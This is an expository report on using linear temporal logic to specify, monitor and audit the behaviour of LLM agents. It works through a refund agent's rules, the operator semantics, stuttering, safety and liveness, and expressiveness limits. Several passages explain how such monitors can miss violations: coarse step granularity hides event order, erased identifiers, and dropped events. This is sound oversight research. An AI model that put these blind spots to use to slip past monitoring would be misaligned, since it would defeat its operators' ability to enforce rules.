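# Linear temporal logic as a specification language for monitoring AI system behaviour

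## Rules about the order of events in an AI system's behaviour

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about the order of events. Computer scientists began using it in the late 1970s to state what a program must do while it runs. Researchers now apply it to agents in which a large language model (LLM) picks one action after another, such as looking up an account or paying out money. Software can turn an LTL rule into a monitor, a program that follows the agent step by step, or reads its log afterwards, and reports whether the agent has kept the rule.

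Such a language is needed because many of the rules a company would impose on a deployed agent concern a sequence of acts, each of which may be harmless on its own. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives examples from customer service and finance: an agent must not ship a product before payment is confirmed, must greet the customer and provide an identification number before any further conversation, and must not process a transaction above $10,000 without a human's authorisation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) mentions the rule that authentication must come before data access. Tools built to constrain agents also support rules of this kind. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, whose *Before* predicate requires that a call to one tool follow an earlier call to another, with conditions on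 the input of the later call, on the state at that moment, and on the input and output of the earlier call.

### A refund agent and two rules

Three atomic propositions can describe the behaviour of a customer-service agent that can check a customer's identity, pay refunds and send notices. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step of a run. *Verified* is true at a step where the agent confirms who the customer is, *refund* at a step where it pays out money, and *notified* at a step where it tells the customer about the payment. A trace is the sequence of steps in one run, with each step written as the set of propositions true at it. The trace omits everything else about a step, such as the wording of the message.

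The company has two rules for this agent:

- R1: no refund before verification.
- R2: every refund is eventually followed by a notification.

R1 is a precedence rule, which forbids one event until another has occurred. R2 is a response rule, which requires that one event eventually follow another. Two short traces show how they work.

| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
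| 1 | verified | refund |
| 2 | refund | verified |
| 3 | nothing | (no further steps yet) |
| 4 | notified | |

Trace A satisfies both rules. Verification happens at step 1, the refund at step 2 and the notice at step 4. The idle step between the refund and the notice doesn't violate R2, because R2 sets no deadline. Trace B violates R1 at step 1, and the verification at step 2 cannot undo the violation. Trace B has neither satisfied nor violated R2 yet, because the agent may still send the notice.

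A filter that inspects each output by itself cannot reliably enforce R1. The payment instructions at step 2 of trace A and step 1 of trace B can be identical, so the filter must treat them alike and either block a legitimate refund or allow an illegitimate one. A checklist at the end of the conversation cannot distinguish the traces either, because *verified* and *refund* occur in both, but in opposite orders. The filter also cannot detect a violation of R2, because the agent breaks that rule by never sending the notice, which leaves no offending output to inspect.

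### Monitoring, auditing and model checking

A company that runs such an agent has often bought the model from someone else, so Alamdari and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, meaning that an observer can supply inputs and record outputs but cannot see the source code, model weights or architecture. They write the output at step t as oₜ = M(i₁, o₁, …, iₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, iₜ), where M is the model, the i's are inputs and the other o's are earlier outputs. The company may still be responsible for the model's outputs. Alamdari and colleagues cite the 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot.

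In the same framework, a monitor is a program that computes a value from the inputs and outputs so far while the system runs. The value can be a verdict, such as violated, satisfied or undecided. A log audit examines the recorded history afterwards, and Alamdari and colleagues define the log auditor to return one verdict for every step of the log. They observe that any monitor yields an auditor, because one can run the monitor on the first step, then on the first two, and so on to the end. For R1 on trace B, this gives undecided, violated, violated, and the first "violated" marks the step at which the agent went wrong. Monitoring and auditing apply the same rule in the same way, but an audit cannot stop a payment that has already gone out.

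Model checking is an older and more ambitious use of temporal logic than monitoring. It requires a model of the system, which consists of a set of states, the permitted moves between them, and the propositions true in each state. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) defines a system as satisfying a formula if all of its traces do. If the refund agent were a fixed workflow in which the payment state could be reached only through the verification state, a model checker could prove that R1 holds in every possible conversation. A monitor examines only one run, so even if trace A satisfies R1, the agent might violate it with the next customer.

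Unlike exhaustive checking, monitoring needs no model of the system. This matters for an LLM agent because its next action can depend on the whole preceding conversation, and nobody has a faithful finite description of its behaviour. Researchers have translated language-model plans into state diagrams and checked those, but the proof then covers only the diagram, and Dantas and colleagues note that the correctness of the diagrams generated by one such system remains unverified. They also report that exhaustive checking becomes intractable as plans lengthen. None of the studies they reviewed demonstrated it on realistic long tasks, where a plan may run to hundreds of actions.

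### From tense logic to programs

Vardi credits modern temporal logic to Arthur Prior, a philosopher interested in free will, divine foreknowledge and modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity). Prior's book *Time and Modality* (1957) extended propositional logic with two operators, one for "sometime in the future" and one for "sometime in the past", both relative to an implicit "now". Early on, the subject was called tense logic. Prior at first treated time as a line. In 1958 Saul Kripke, then a high-school student in Omaha, wrote to him that an undetermined future looks more like a tree, with several possible next moments branching from each one, and Prior went on to develop theories of branching time as well. Computer science inherited both linear and branching time. LTL uses linear time, which suits monitoring because a run that has taken place is a single sequence of steps.

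Prior thought temporal logic could be used to represent time-delay in computer circuits. Its application to programs became established with *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. The existing theory of program correctness covered only programs that take an input, compute and stop. Under that theory, a program was correct if its result stood in the right relation to its input. Pnueli wanted to cover programs such as operating systems, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". An operating system is correct if it keeps responding properly to the requests it receives.

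Pnueli reduced the prevailing notions of correctness to two: invariance, which means that a property holds throughout the run, and eventuality, which means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow. Earlier work had expressed such requirements by attaching an explicit time value to every event. Pnueli thought this might be too powerful, because it obscured which properties of time a proof needs. He instead took a tense logic from Rescher and Urquhart's book *Temporal Logic* and adapted a fragment of it with only two operators, "always" and "eventually".

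R2 is an eventuality in exactly Pnueli's sense, with the refund as the request and the notice as the response. Rules like R1, which say that one event must not happen before another, appear in the paper only in a remark about fairness: if user A asks for a resource before user B does, B should not receive it first. Pnueli set this aside as a more complex kind of requirement. Present-day LTL can express it because it also has an "until" operator, based on one that the logician Hans Kamp introduced in a 1968 dissertation. The refund agent is closer to Pnueli's operating system than to the programs of the older theory, because it takes requests for as long as the company runs it and has no final result by which to judge it.

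### Reasons for choosing a temporal logic

For R1 alone, a sentence in the agent's instructions and a few lines of code are probably a better solution than LTL. The sentence states the rule, and the code enforces it by recording whether verification has happened and checking that record before each payment. The case for LTL gets stronger as the number of rules grows and as more people have to agree on what the rules mean.

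A rule written in prose can leave open questions that a formula has to settle. "Notify the customer after a refund" does not specify whether the notice must come at once or whether one notice may cover two refunds. Under the LTL reading of R2, one notice after two refunds is enough, so a company that wants a separate notice for each refund needs a stricter rule. Alamdari and colleagues therefore recommend a formal language when others need to understand the user's intent precisely. However, an exact formula can still misstate the requirement, and Dantas and colleagues warn that a checker using such a formula can pass an unsafe plan and give false assurance.

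Formulas can also be combined with "and", so a single formula can require both R1 and R2. Engineers have often instead drawn automata by hand (diagrams of states, with arrows for the events that lead from one to the next), but these are much harder to combine. In the worst case, the diagram for two rules together needs a state for every pair of states in the separate diagrams. Ten rules with three states each could thus require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, too many to draw by hand.

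A third reason is that an LTL formula can allow for any delay between events without listing each case. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. The company complies whether it pays the same day or months later, however many unrelated events occur in between. In their experiments, a language model asked to judge the same log did worse as the distance between the events grew. But ignoring the length of a delay is useful only where that length doesn't matter. Pnueli already treated questions such as whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds as a separate domain, and R2 would be satisfied even if a customer waited a year for notice of a refund.

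Finally, a program can translate the formula into a monitor, so the person who writes the rule does not have to write the monitor, and the software can build a new one when the rule changes. The mathematical basis for this translation predates LTL. In 1962 Julius Richard Büchi proved that any sentence of a more expressive logic of sequences can be converted into an equivalent finite automaton. Vardi likens this conversion to compiling a high-level specification into a low-level one.

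The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contains monitors that compare its execution with a specification while it runs. For some time, developers could write these specifications only as deterministic automata, in which each event leads to exactly one next state. In July 2025 the developer Nam Cao submitted support for LTL, explaining in the accompanying message, *rv* (Cao, 2025), that for some complex specifications the automaton had turned out "complicated, hard to understand, and error-prone". *Extending run-time verification for the kernel* (Alden, 2025) reported that the work had gone through eleven revisions since March of that year.

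The Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic* describes how developers write the operators as English words because readers of the rules may not know the logic. One sample rule, a single line long, requires a program that has acquired something to release it before the program is killed or crashes. A tool named rvgen turns that line into an automaton in the programming language C. Some rules in actual use are simpler. The kernel documentation's *Real-time application monitors* gives the full text of one that forbids time-critical tasks from ever triggering a page fault, an interruption that occurs when the data a program needs is not ready in memory.

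This evidence is limited. Cao was arguing for the adoption of his own code, and neither he nor the documentation reports how many errors occurred under each method. The documentation claims only that LTL is more concise and intuitive "for some cases". Monitoring is also easier in the kernel than for an AI agent, because kernel monitors read events from fixed points in the code, whereas someone has to decide whether a paragraph of chat counts as *verified*.

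### How common temporal logic is in work on agents

The best available count comes from Dantas and colleagues, who searched six databases in May 2026 for work published since 2022 on how to specify what LLM agents may do, verify that their plans comply, and enforce compliance. Of the 38 studies they included, 13 (34%) use temporal logic as their formal basis, more than use any other. Nine use methods without a single formal basis, such as having one language model criticise another's plan. Theorem proving and methods based on graphs or automata account for about four each.

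Some of the 13 papers use logics other than LTL, such as computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures, and signal temporal logic (STL), which deals with continuous measurements such as speed. The count also includes the paper on Agent-C. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* translates Agent-C's *Before* predicate into first-order logic with explicit time variables, which Pnueli had wanted to avoid. Three of the 13 translate English into temporal logic in general and involve no agent. When three of the survey's authors screened a sample of records again in September 2026, all three authors judged that these papers fell outside the survey's criteria. Without them the share is 10 of 35, or 29%.

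Even that figure is uncertain. Two of the eight search phrases contained "temporal logic" or "LTL", which must have favoured studies that use temporal logic. On the other hand, the repeated search found ten eligible studies that the first had missed, at least two of them on checking agents at run time. Temporal logic is fairly clearly a leading choice among researchers who specify agent behaviour formally, but the survey did not measure how many companies use it on deployed agents.

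The survey also classifies studies by when checking takes place, which matters more for monitoring than the total number of studies. Of the 13 temporal-logic studies, ten translate requirements or check a finished plan before the agent acts, and three operate while the agent runs. None applies temporal logic to the log of a completed run. The six studies in the survey that assess behaviour afterwards use benchmarks or a language model's own critique.

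## The operators of linear temporal logic and their exact meaning

LTL has two basic temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). The other operators in R1 and R2, such as "eventually" and "always", are shorthand for formulas built from X, U and propositional logic.

### The grammar

One line gives all the ways to build a formula:

φ ::= true | p | not φ | φ and ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

The letter p stands for any atomic proposition, and φ and ψ stand for any formulas, so formulas can be nested to any depth. For example, *refund* is a formula, so "not refund" and "(not refund) U verified" are formulas as well. The connectives "or" and "→" (if … then) are abbreviations too: "φ or ψ" is short for not(not φ and not ψ), and "φ → ψ" is short for (not φ) or ψ. An implication is therefore true at any step where its left side is false.

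Papers differ in their choice of basic connectives. *Non-Wellfounded and Cyclic Proofs for LTL* (2026) starts from "false" and "→", but its only temporal primitives are X and U, as in the work of Alamdari and colleagues. By convention, operators that take one formula bind more tightly than U, so "not p U q" means (not p) U q.

### Truth at a step of an infinite trace

A formula has a truth value at every step of a trace. Let σ = σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … be an infinite trace, where σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. The expression "σ, i ⊨ φ" means that φ is true at step i of σ, and six conditions settle when that is so:

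- σ, i ⊨ true, for every i.
- σ, i ⊨ p if and only if p belongs to σᵢ. A proposition is true at a step if it is in that step's set.
- σ, i ⊨ not φ if and only if φ is false at step i.
- σ, i ⊨ φ and ψ if and only if φ and ψ are both true at step i.
- σ, i ⊨ X φ if and only if σ, i+1 ⊨ φ. "Next φ" is true now if φ is true one step later.
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is a step j ≥ i with σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j. In words, ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step from now until just before then.

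A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

The condition for X assumes that each step has exactly one immediate successor. Time is then discrete, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* describes as the usual choice in computer science. The natural sciences more commonly use dense or continuous time, where another moment lies between any two. Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, adopted discrete time for programs and made the sequence of states infinite. A conversation with a refund agent ends, but it can be fitted to these definitions by adding an infinite series of empty steps after the last real one. The alternative is LTLf, the version of the logic for finite traces. As *LeanLTL* (2025) explains, it splits X into a strong next, which is false at the last step, and a weak next, which is true there.

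U differs from the everyday word "until". "The shop was open until six" suggests that the shop then closed, whereas p U q allows p to stay true after q has occurred. More importantly, p U q is false if q never occurs, even if p is true forever. Also, p need not be true at the step where q occurs, because the condition on k stops just before j. If q is true at the current step, p U q is true there whatever the value of p, since there are no steps at which p must be checked.

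### Eventually, always, weak until and release

"Eventually p", or F p, is short for true U p. Since "true" holds at every step, F p requires only that p hold at the current step or some later one. "Always p", or G p, is short for not F not p, which means that p holds at the current step and every later one. Because both operators include the current step, a notice sent in the same step as a refund makes F notified true at that step.

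Weak until drops the requirement that q must occur. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) gives the usual definition:

p W q = (p U q) or G p

Either q occurs and p is true until then, or p is true for ever.

The formula p release q is defined as not((not p) U (not q)). It means that q stays true up to and including the first step where p is true, or forever if p is never true. The operator is called release because p ends the requirement that q stay true. Most papers write it as R, which is unrelated to the names R1 and R2. The order of its arguments is easy to confuse. *Non-Wellfounded and Cyclic Proofs for LTL* uses the same definition as this report, but *LeanLTL* describes p R q with the roles reversed, so that p stays true until q arrives.

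### R1 and R2 as formulas

The company's two rules can now take their exact form:

- R1: (not refund) W verified
- R2: G(refund → F notified)

R1 is what Manna and Pnueli call a precedence property. They associated this class with the until operator and placed it alongside the invariance and eventuality properties of Pnueli's 1977 paper. R2 combines invariance and eventuality, since it requires an eventuality to hold at every step.

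The table gives the value of both formulas at each step of traces A and B, each extended at the end with infinitely many empty steps.

| Step | Trace A | R1 on A | R2 on A | Trace B | R1 on B | R2 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | true | true | nothing | false | false |
| 1 | verified | true | true | refund | false | false |
| 2 | refund | **false** | true | verified | true | true |
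| 3 | nothing | true | true | nothing | true | true |
| 4 | notified | true | true | nothing | true | true |
| 5 onwards | nothing | true | true | nothing | true | true |

A trace satisfies a rule exactly when the rule is true in row 0, so trace A satisfies both rules and trace B satisfies neither. On trace B, R1 is false because the refund precedes the verification. R2 was undecided during the conversation, but it is now false too because the trace continues with endless empty steps, which contain no notice.

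R1 is false at step 2 of trace A, although the agent did nothing wrong there. The operators refer only to the current step and later ones, so the verification at step 1 doesn't count when R1 is evaluated at step 2. This is harmless because the rule is evaluated at step 0. But if a company wrote G in front of R1, perhaps to stress that the rule always applies, every refund would have to coincide with a new verification.

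From step 5 onward, R1 and R2 are both true because nothing happens. R1 is true because G(not refund), the second half of the definition of W, is true. R2 is true because *refund* is false at each of these steps, which makes each implication true.

#### Why R1 needs the weak until

Suppose a customer asks about opening hours and leaves. The agent neither verifies an identity nor pays a refund, so every step of the trace is empty. R1 is true on this trace, as it should be, because G(not refund) holds. The formula (not refund) U verified is false because *verified* never occurs. A monitor for the U version would treat verification as still required in every such conversation, and an audit that assumed nothing happens after the log ends would report a violation. The two versions agree on traces A and B, so testing only those traces would not reveal the mistake.

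The U version is the right choice for a company that does want the agent to verify every customer. It is equivalent to the conjunction of R1 and F verified, which requires both that the precedence rule holds and that verification eventually happens.

#### Verification and refund in the same step

If *verified* and *refund* first become true at the same step, R1 is true. The definition requires "not refund" only at the steps before *verified*, and there has been no refund at those steps. A company that wants verification to come at a strictly earlier step can use release instead:

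verified release (not refund)

By definition this is not((not verified) U refund), so no refund occurs without a verification at some earlier step. It is false if the first verification and the first refund share a step, and otherwise agrees with R1. Which version is better depends on what a step is. If one step is one tool call, the agent cannot verify and issue a refund in the same step, so the two versions agree.

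### Negations and expansion laws

The definitions give each operator a rule for its negation. They also give every operator except X a law that splits the formula into a part about the current step and a part about the next one.

| Formula | Its negation | Expansion law |
|---|---|---|
| X p | X(not p) | (none) |
| F p | G(not p) | p or X F p |
| G p | F(not p) | p and X G p |
| p U q | (not p) release (not q) | q or (p and X(p U q)) |
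| p W q | (not q) U (not p and not q) | q or (p and X(p W q)) |
| p release q | (not p) U (not q) | q and (p or X(p release q)) |

Logicians call pairs such as F and G duals, because negating one gives the other applied to a negated formula. X is its own dual, because if p is not true at the next step, then "not p" is true at the next step. This depends on there always being a next step. The table covers only a few of the known laws. *A Calculational Deductive System for Linear Temporal Logic* (Warford, Vega and Staley, 2020) proves a larger collection of LTL theorems with four inference rules.

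Negating a formula gives an exact description of its violations, which an auditor can look for in a log. The negation of R1 is (not verified) U (refund and not verified), which describes a refund with no verification at that step or earlier. The negation of R2 is F(refund and G(not notified)), which describes a refund with no notice at that step or later. No finite log can contain a complete violation of R2, because the absence of notice must continue forever.

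The expansion law for U follows from its truth condition. Suppose that p U q is true at step i, with q occurring at step j. If j = i, then q is true now. If j is later, then p must be true now, and the same step j makes p U q true at step i+1. The argument also works in reverse, which gives:

p U q = q or (p and X(p U q))

A monitor can run on this law, because it reduces a question about an infinite future to a check of the current step and a formula to carry forward. Weak until follows the same pattern, so R1 is equivalent to:

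verified or ((not refund) and X R1)

At step 0 of both traces, *verified* and *refund* are false, so the right-hand side reduces to X R1 and the monitor must check R1 again at step 1. On trace A, *verified* is true at step 1, so the formula becomes true and nothing remains to check. On trace B, *verified* is false and *refund* is true at step 1, so the formula becomes false. The monitor detects this violation at step 1 without needing later steps.

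This also explains why the false value at step 2 of trace A does not affect the monitor. By then the monitor has finished with R1 and does not start the rule again.

The law for G expands R2 to (refund → F notified) and X R2. In trace A, the refund at step 2 means that F notified must hold there. By the law for F, this obligation carries over through step 3, and the notice at step 4 satisfies it. In trace B, no notice ever satisfies the obligation, so it carries over for ever.

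U and W have expansion laws of the same form, and their values differ only when the decision is postponed forever. On the trace of empty steps, the laws for (not refund) U verified and for R1 both reduce at every step to "the value now equals the value at the next step". This equation holds whether the value is true at every step or false at every step. By definition, the W formula is true on this trace and the U formula is false, which makes W the greatest solution of the equation and U the least. A monitor that only applied the law step by step would never reach a verdict on either formula on this trace.

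### Nested operators

The order of nested operators can change the meaning completely. GF p is true if, at every step, p is true then or later. On an infinite trace this means that p is true infinitely often. FG p is true if p is true for ever from some step on. Spelling out the conditions shows the difference:

- GF p: for every step i there is a step j ≥ i at which p is true.
- FG p: there is a step i such that p is true at every step j ≥ i.

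FG p implies GF p, but not the other way round. If p is true at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on and false at the others, then GF p is true and FG p is false. For an agent that serves customers indefinitely, GF notified means that it keeps sending notices forever, although the gaps between them may keep growing. FG(not refund) means that it eventually stops paying refunds for good. The negation of GF p is FG(not p), so GF refund is false exactly when FG(not refund) is true. The first million steps of a trace don't affect whether either kind of formula is true at step 0, because both depend only on what happens in the long run.

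Another common nesting puts two events in order. The formula "F verified and F refund" requires both events but leaves their order open, so it is true on traces A and B alike. To fix the order, one can place the later event inside the earlier one:

F(verified and X F refund)

This formula means the agent verifies the customer at some step and pays a refund at some strictly later step. It is true on trace A and false on trace B. Alamdari and colleagues use a formula of this form to require that an object be picked up and later put down. The X matters if the two events can share a step. Without it, the formula becomes F(verified and F refund), which is true even if both events occur only once, at the same step, because F includes the present.

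The formula is true if at least one verification is followed by a refund. If an agent pays a refund, then verifies the customer, then pays another refund, F(verified and X F refund) is true even though the first refund violated R1.

### What counts as one step

The truth conditions do not specify how much activity makes up a step. Pnueli left this choice to the person modelling a program, who could treat the update of a variable as one indivisible step, or split it in two if a second program might interfere between the reading of the old value and the writing of the new one. For language models, Alamdari and colleagues define a step as an input and the output that follows it. They also allow each sentence of a response to be a step, with an empty input for every sentence after the first. A step could also be a token (a word or piece of a word, which the model generates one at a time), a tool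 call or a whole turn of the conversation.

This choice matters most for formulas that contain X. Suppose that the company replaces R2 with a stricter rule, that the notice must come at the step right after the refund:

G(refund → X notified)

In one turn, the agent calls the payment tool and then writes a two-sentence message that first thanks the customer for waiting and then reports the payment. In its next turn, the agent says goodbye. The table assumes that a proposition becomes true at the step that completes the corresponding act.

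| One step is | From the refund onwards | Stricter rule | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a token | refund, many empty steps, notified | false | true |
| a tool call or a sentence | refund, one empty step, notified | false | true |
| a tool call or a whole message | refund, notified | true | true |
| a turn | refund and notified together, then an empty step | false | true |

The agent behaves identically in all four rows, but the stricter rule is true in only one. When each step is a turn, the notice comes too early for that rule because it falls in the same step as the refund. R2 is true in all four because it contains no X, and its F covers the present step as well as all later ones.

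Leslie Lamport's *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983) introduced a general treatment of this problem. A stuttering step is a step that repeats the state before it, and a formula is invariant under stuttering if adding or removing such steps never changes its truth value. Lamport's *Stuttering Steps* (2018) compares the record of a system's run to a video. A higher frame rate shows the same state on more frames, but the video still shows the same system, so it should satisfy the same specification. Formulas that use X can violate this principle. If p is true at step 0 and false at step 1, X p is false at step 0, but repeating step 0 makes it true. *Events in Property Patterns* uses the same case to contrast X p with G p, which repetition cannot affect.

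Every formula without X is invariant under stuttering. *On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic* (2009) states this result along with a converse proved by Doron Peled and Thomas Wilke: any LTL property that is invariant under stuttering can be written without X. Some formulas that contain X are also invariant. For example, F(not p and X p), which means that p changes from false to true at some point, is equivalent to F(not p and F p). *Events in Linear-Time Properties* reports that users of SPIN, a widely used model checker, seldom write properties about such changes because they wrongly believe that every formula containing X is sensitive to stuttering. It can be difficult to tell by inspection whether a formula is sensitive. F(p and X F q) is, because a single step containing both p and q does not satisfy it but two copies of that step do. An algorithm can decide the question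 for any formula, but *Events in Property Patterns* notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

Avoiding X solves only part of the problem for an AI agent. Invariance under stuttering covers only repeated copies of a step, but dividing an agent's behaviour more finely usually adds empty steps between events. These steps do not affect R1 and R2, because an empty step contains no refund. They can change the value of "verified U refund", even though it contains no X. The formula is true if a refund immediately follows a verification at step 0, but false if an empty step comes between them.

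A coarser division can also hide the order of events that a rule depends on. If an agent pays a refund and then verifies the customer in the same turn, a trace with one step per turn makes *refund* and *verified* true at the same step. R1 is then true if neither event occurred earlier. The release version is false, but it would also be false for an agent that verified first and then paid within that turn. No formula can distinguish the two agents, because their traces are identical. To enforce R1, the company has to make its steps small enough that a verification and a refund never share one, for example by recording each tool call as a separate step.

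## Which rules linear temporal logic can and cannot express

A finite log can contain a complete violation of R1 but not of R2. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) classifies rules about infinite traces based on this difference.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of infinite traces, namely those that comply with a rule. Lamport had already described two kinds informally: a safety property means that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property that some good thing eventually does. The formal definitions are:

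- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps has at least one continuation that belongs to P.

The bad thing must therefore happen at an identifiable step, and no later step can remedy it. The good thing need not be a single event. For example, the liveness property GF notified requires infinitely many notices.

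R1 is a safety property because a premature refund violates it whatever happens later. R2 is a liveness property because any finite log can be extended to satisfy it, by adding a step with a notice and then empty steps forever. R2 is not a safety property, because Trace B followed by empty steps forever violates it, although a notice after any number of those steps would still have satisfied it.

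A deadline changes the classification. Rule R3 requires the notice at the same step as the refund or at one of the next two:

R3: G(refund → (notified or X notified or X X notified))

A trace that violates R3 has a refund at some step i and no notice at steps i, i+1 and i+2. The trace up to step i+2 is enough to establish the violation, so R3 is a safety property. Trace A satisfies R3 because the refund is at step 2 and the notice is at step 4. In trace B the refund is at step 1, so the violation becomes certain if there is no notice at step 3. R3 is stricter than R2, and because it contains X, whether it holds also depends on what the company counts as a step.

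Some rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is until, as in (not refund) U verified, which combines the safety property R1 with the liveness property F verified. Alpern and Schneider, who give until as an example, proved that every property, including every property LTL can express, is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S contain every trace whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. S is the smallest safety property that includes P. Let L contain P and every trace outside S, so the traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L, and otherwise all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

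*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves the same theorem using guarantee properties, the complements of safety properties. A finite run can permanently satisfy a guarantee property. For example, a single verification is enough to satisfy `F verified`.

The conjunction of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. FG notified and FG(not notified) are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider use such a pair to show that any property is the conjunction of two liveness properties. R1, for example, is equivalent to (R1 or FG notified) and (R1 or FG(not notified)). A monitor that checked the two halves separately would never find a violation of either, although trace B violates their conjunction at step 1. Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" more broadly, for any temporal formula that an agent's plan should satisfy, which would include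 R2.

### Kamp's theorem and the even-step rule

First-order logic offers another way to write rules about traces. Its formulas refer to steps by variables, compare which step comes earlier, and use "for every step" and "there is a step". R2 becomes:

∀x (refund(x) → ∃y (y ≥ x and notified(y)))

Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that a temporal logic with until and its past-time counterpart, since, can express everything that this first-order logic can say about a given moment. *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) gives a simpler proof and an algorithm for translating first-order formulas into this temporal logic. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed in 1980 that the future operators are enough for rules evaluated at step 0, so LTL and first-order logic over traces can express exactly the same rules.

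Translating LTL into the first-order logic only requires replacing one operator at a time. In the other direction, Rabinovich notes, the resulting temporal formula can be so long that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its length. But LTL is much easier to reason about. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete for LTL, whereas for the first-order logic no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

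Logicians called LTL "expressively complete" because Kamp's theorem shows that it can express the same properties as first-order logic over linear time. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, objected to the name because some simple rules cannot be expressed in either logic. For example, neither can require an agent to check for a stop instruction from staff at every even step while leaving checks at odd steps optional. Let p be true whenever the agent checks. The obvious formula, "p and G(p → X X p)", is too strict because if the agent checks at one odd step, it must also check at every later odd step.

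Wolper proved that no LTL formula expresses the rule that p is true at every even step. Consider the traces in which p is true everywhere except at one step i. They satisfy the rule if i is odd and violate it if i is even. Each X moves the evaluation one step closer to step i, so a formula with n X's can be used to determine i only if i is at most n. The other operators don't help, because they can't be used to count the identical steps before step i. The formula therefore has the same value for i = n+1 and i = n+2, although one of these traces satisfies the rule and the other violates it.

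Wolper's remedy was to add operators defined by simple grammars, which leaves the complexity of satisfiability unchanged. Another remedy is to assert in the formula that some hidden proposition alternates between true and false, but deciding satisfiability then becomes as hard as in first-order logic. For monitoring, a remedy that needs less computation is to have the program that records the trace write a proposition *even* at every other step, so that the rule becomes G(even → p). Recording extra propositions in this way also overcomes several of the limits below.

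### Past operators

An auditor who finds a refund in a log will look backwards for the verification. Past operators allow a formula to do the same. "Once p" is true if p is true now or was true at some earlier step. "p since q" is true if q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that, up to the present. R1 then reads:

G(refund → once verified)

This formula is equivalent to the earlier version, but the implication inside the G is easier to work with. On trace A, the implication is true at every step, including step 2, where the future version of R1 was false. On trace B, it is false only at step 1, where the fault is.

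Past operators add no expressive power when formulas are evaluated at step 0, because every formula that contains them has an equivalent there that refers only to the present and future. But that equivalent can be exponentially longer. Suppose the agent must not ask for a second verification while ten yes-or-no account settings all have their starting values. A past formula can compare each setting with its value at step 0. The obvious future version needs a separate case for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible starting combinations.

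Any rule of the form G(past formula) is a safety property, because whether the past formula is true at a given step depends only on the steps up to that point. A monitor can also drop the G and report the value of the past formula at each step. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) does this for an agent that handles computer incidents. The agent may apply a fix only if an approval came at most six steps earlier and a backup checkpoint at most three steps earlier. The choice matters when software blocks forbidden requests. An unapproved request permanently violates the G version even if the software stops it, so software that blocks requests whenever the G version is violated would also reject every later, properly approved request. Without the G, the software would block the unapproved request and still permit the approved ones.

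### Data, clock time and quantities

The notice should concern the same order as the refund. R2 does not require this: if the agent refunds orders 17 and 18 and then sends a notice about order 17, R2 is true. With a fixed list of orders, the company could define a pair of propositions for each one. For orders not known in advance it needs first-order LTL, whose propositions take arguments:

G ∀x (refund(x) → F notified(x))

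No algorithm can decide in general whether such a formula is satisfiable, so software cannot always detect that two rules contradict each other. The monitor must also store every order that does not yet have a notice.

Running a separate copy of the R2 monitor for each order avoids the need for first-order logic, provided that no rule relates two orders. Ferrando tested the same approach with incidents instead of orders, under the rule that the agent may report on an incident only after approval for that incident. With a separate monitor state for each incident, the system made all eight reporting decisions correctly, blocking six unsafe requests and permitting two safe ones. After Ferrando erased the incident identifiers, the system allowed a report on one incident based on approval for another.

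Clock time is similarly difficult to express. R3 counts steps, so it doesn't suit a requirement that the customer receive the notice within 24 hours. If the trace had one step per second, the rule would need 86,401 alternatives instead of R3's three. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators instead, as in G(refund → F[0, 24 h] notified). The trace must then carry reliable timestamps, and satisfiability is undecidable for unrestricted metric formulas over continuous time. Step counts can also be wrong. Ferrando points out that if a filter drops diagnostic events before they reach the monitor, an old approval appears more recent than it is.

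A proposition such as *large refund* can mean that a refund exceeds a fixed limit, say $100. It cannot express the rule that the agent must never refund more than the customer paid, because both amounts vary and the payment may have happened many steps earlier. Extensions of LTL with arithmetic can compare numerical variables. They become undecidable when formulas can carry values from step to step without restriction, and the computation needed to monitor them depends on the arithmetic allowed.

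Sometimes the company wants to know how close the agent came to breaking a rule. Refunds of $99 and $5 are both within the $100 limit, so LTL assigns them the same value. Signal temporal logic can give the margin, which is $1 for the first refund and $95 for the second. For two rules joined by "and", it takes the smaller margin, so someone must first choose a common scale for quantities such as dollars of refund and minutes of delay.

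LTL can express some rules about rates but not others. It can express "at most ten refunds in any 100 steps", because only finitely many patterns break the rule, but a formula that lists every way to place eleven refunds in 100 steps has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ cases. No LTL formula of any length can express the rule that at least 95% of all refunds so far have had a notice, because checking it may require tracking an unlimited number of open refunds. Logics with counting operators can express both rules, but their monitors must keep running totals or a record of the current window.

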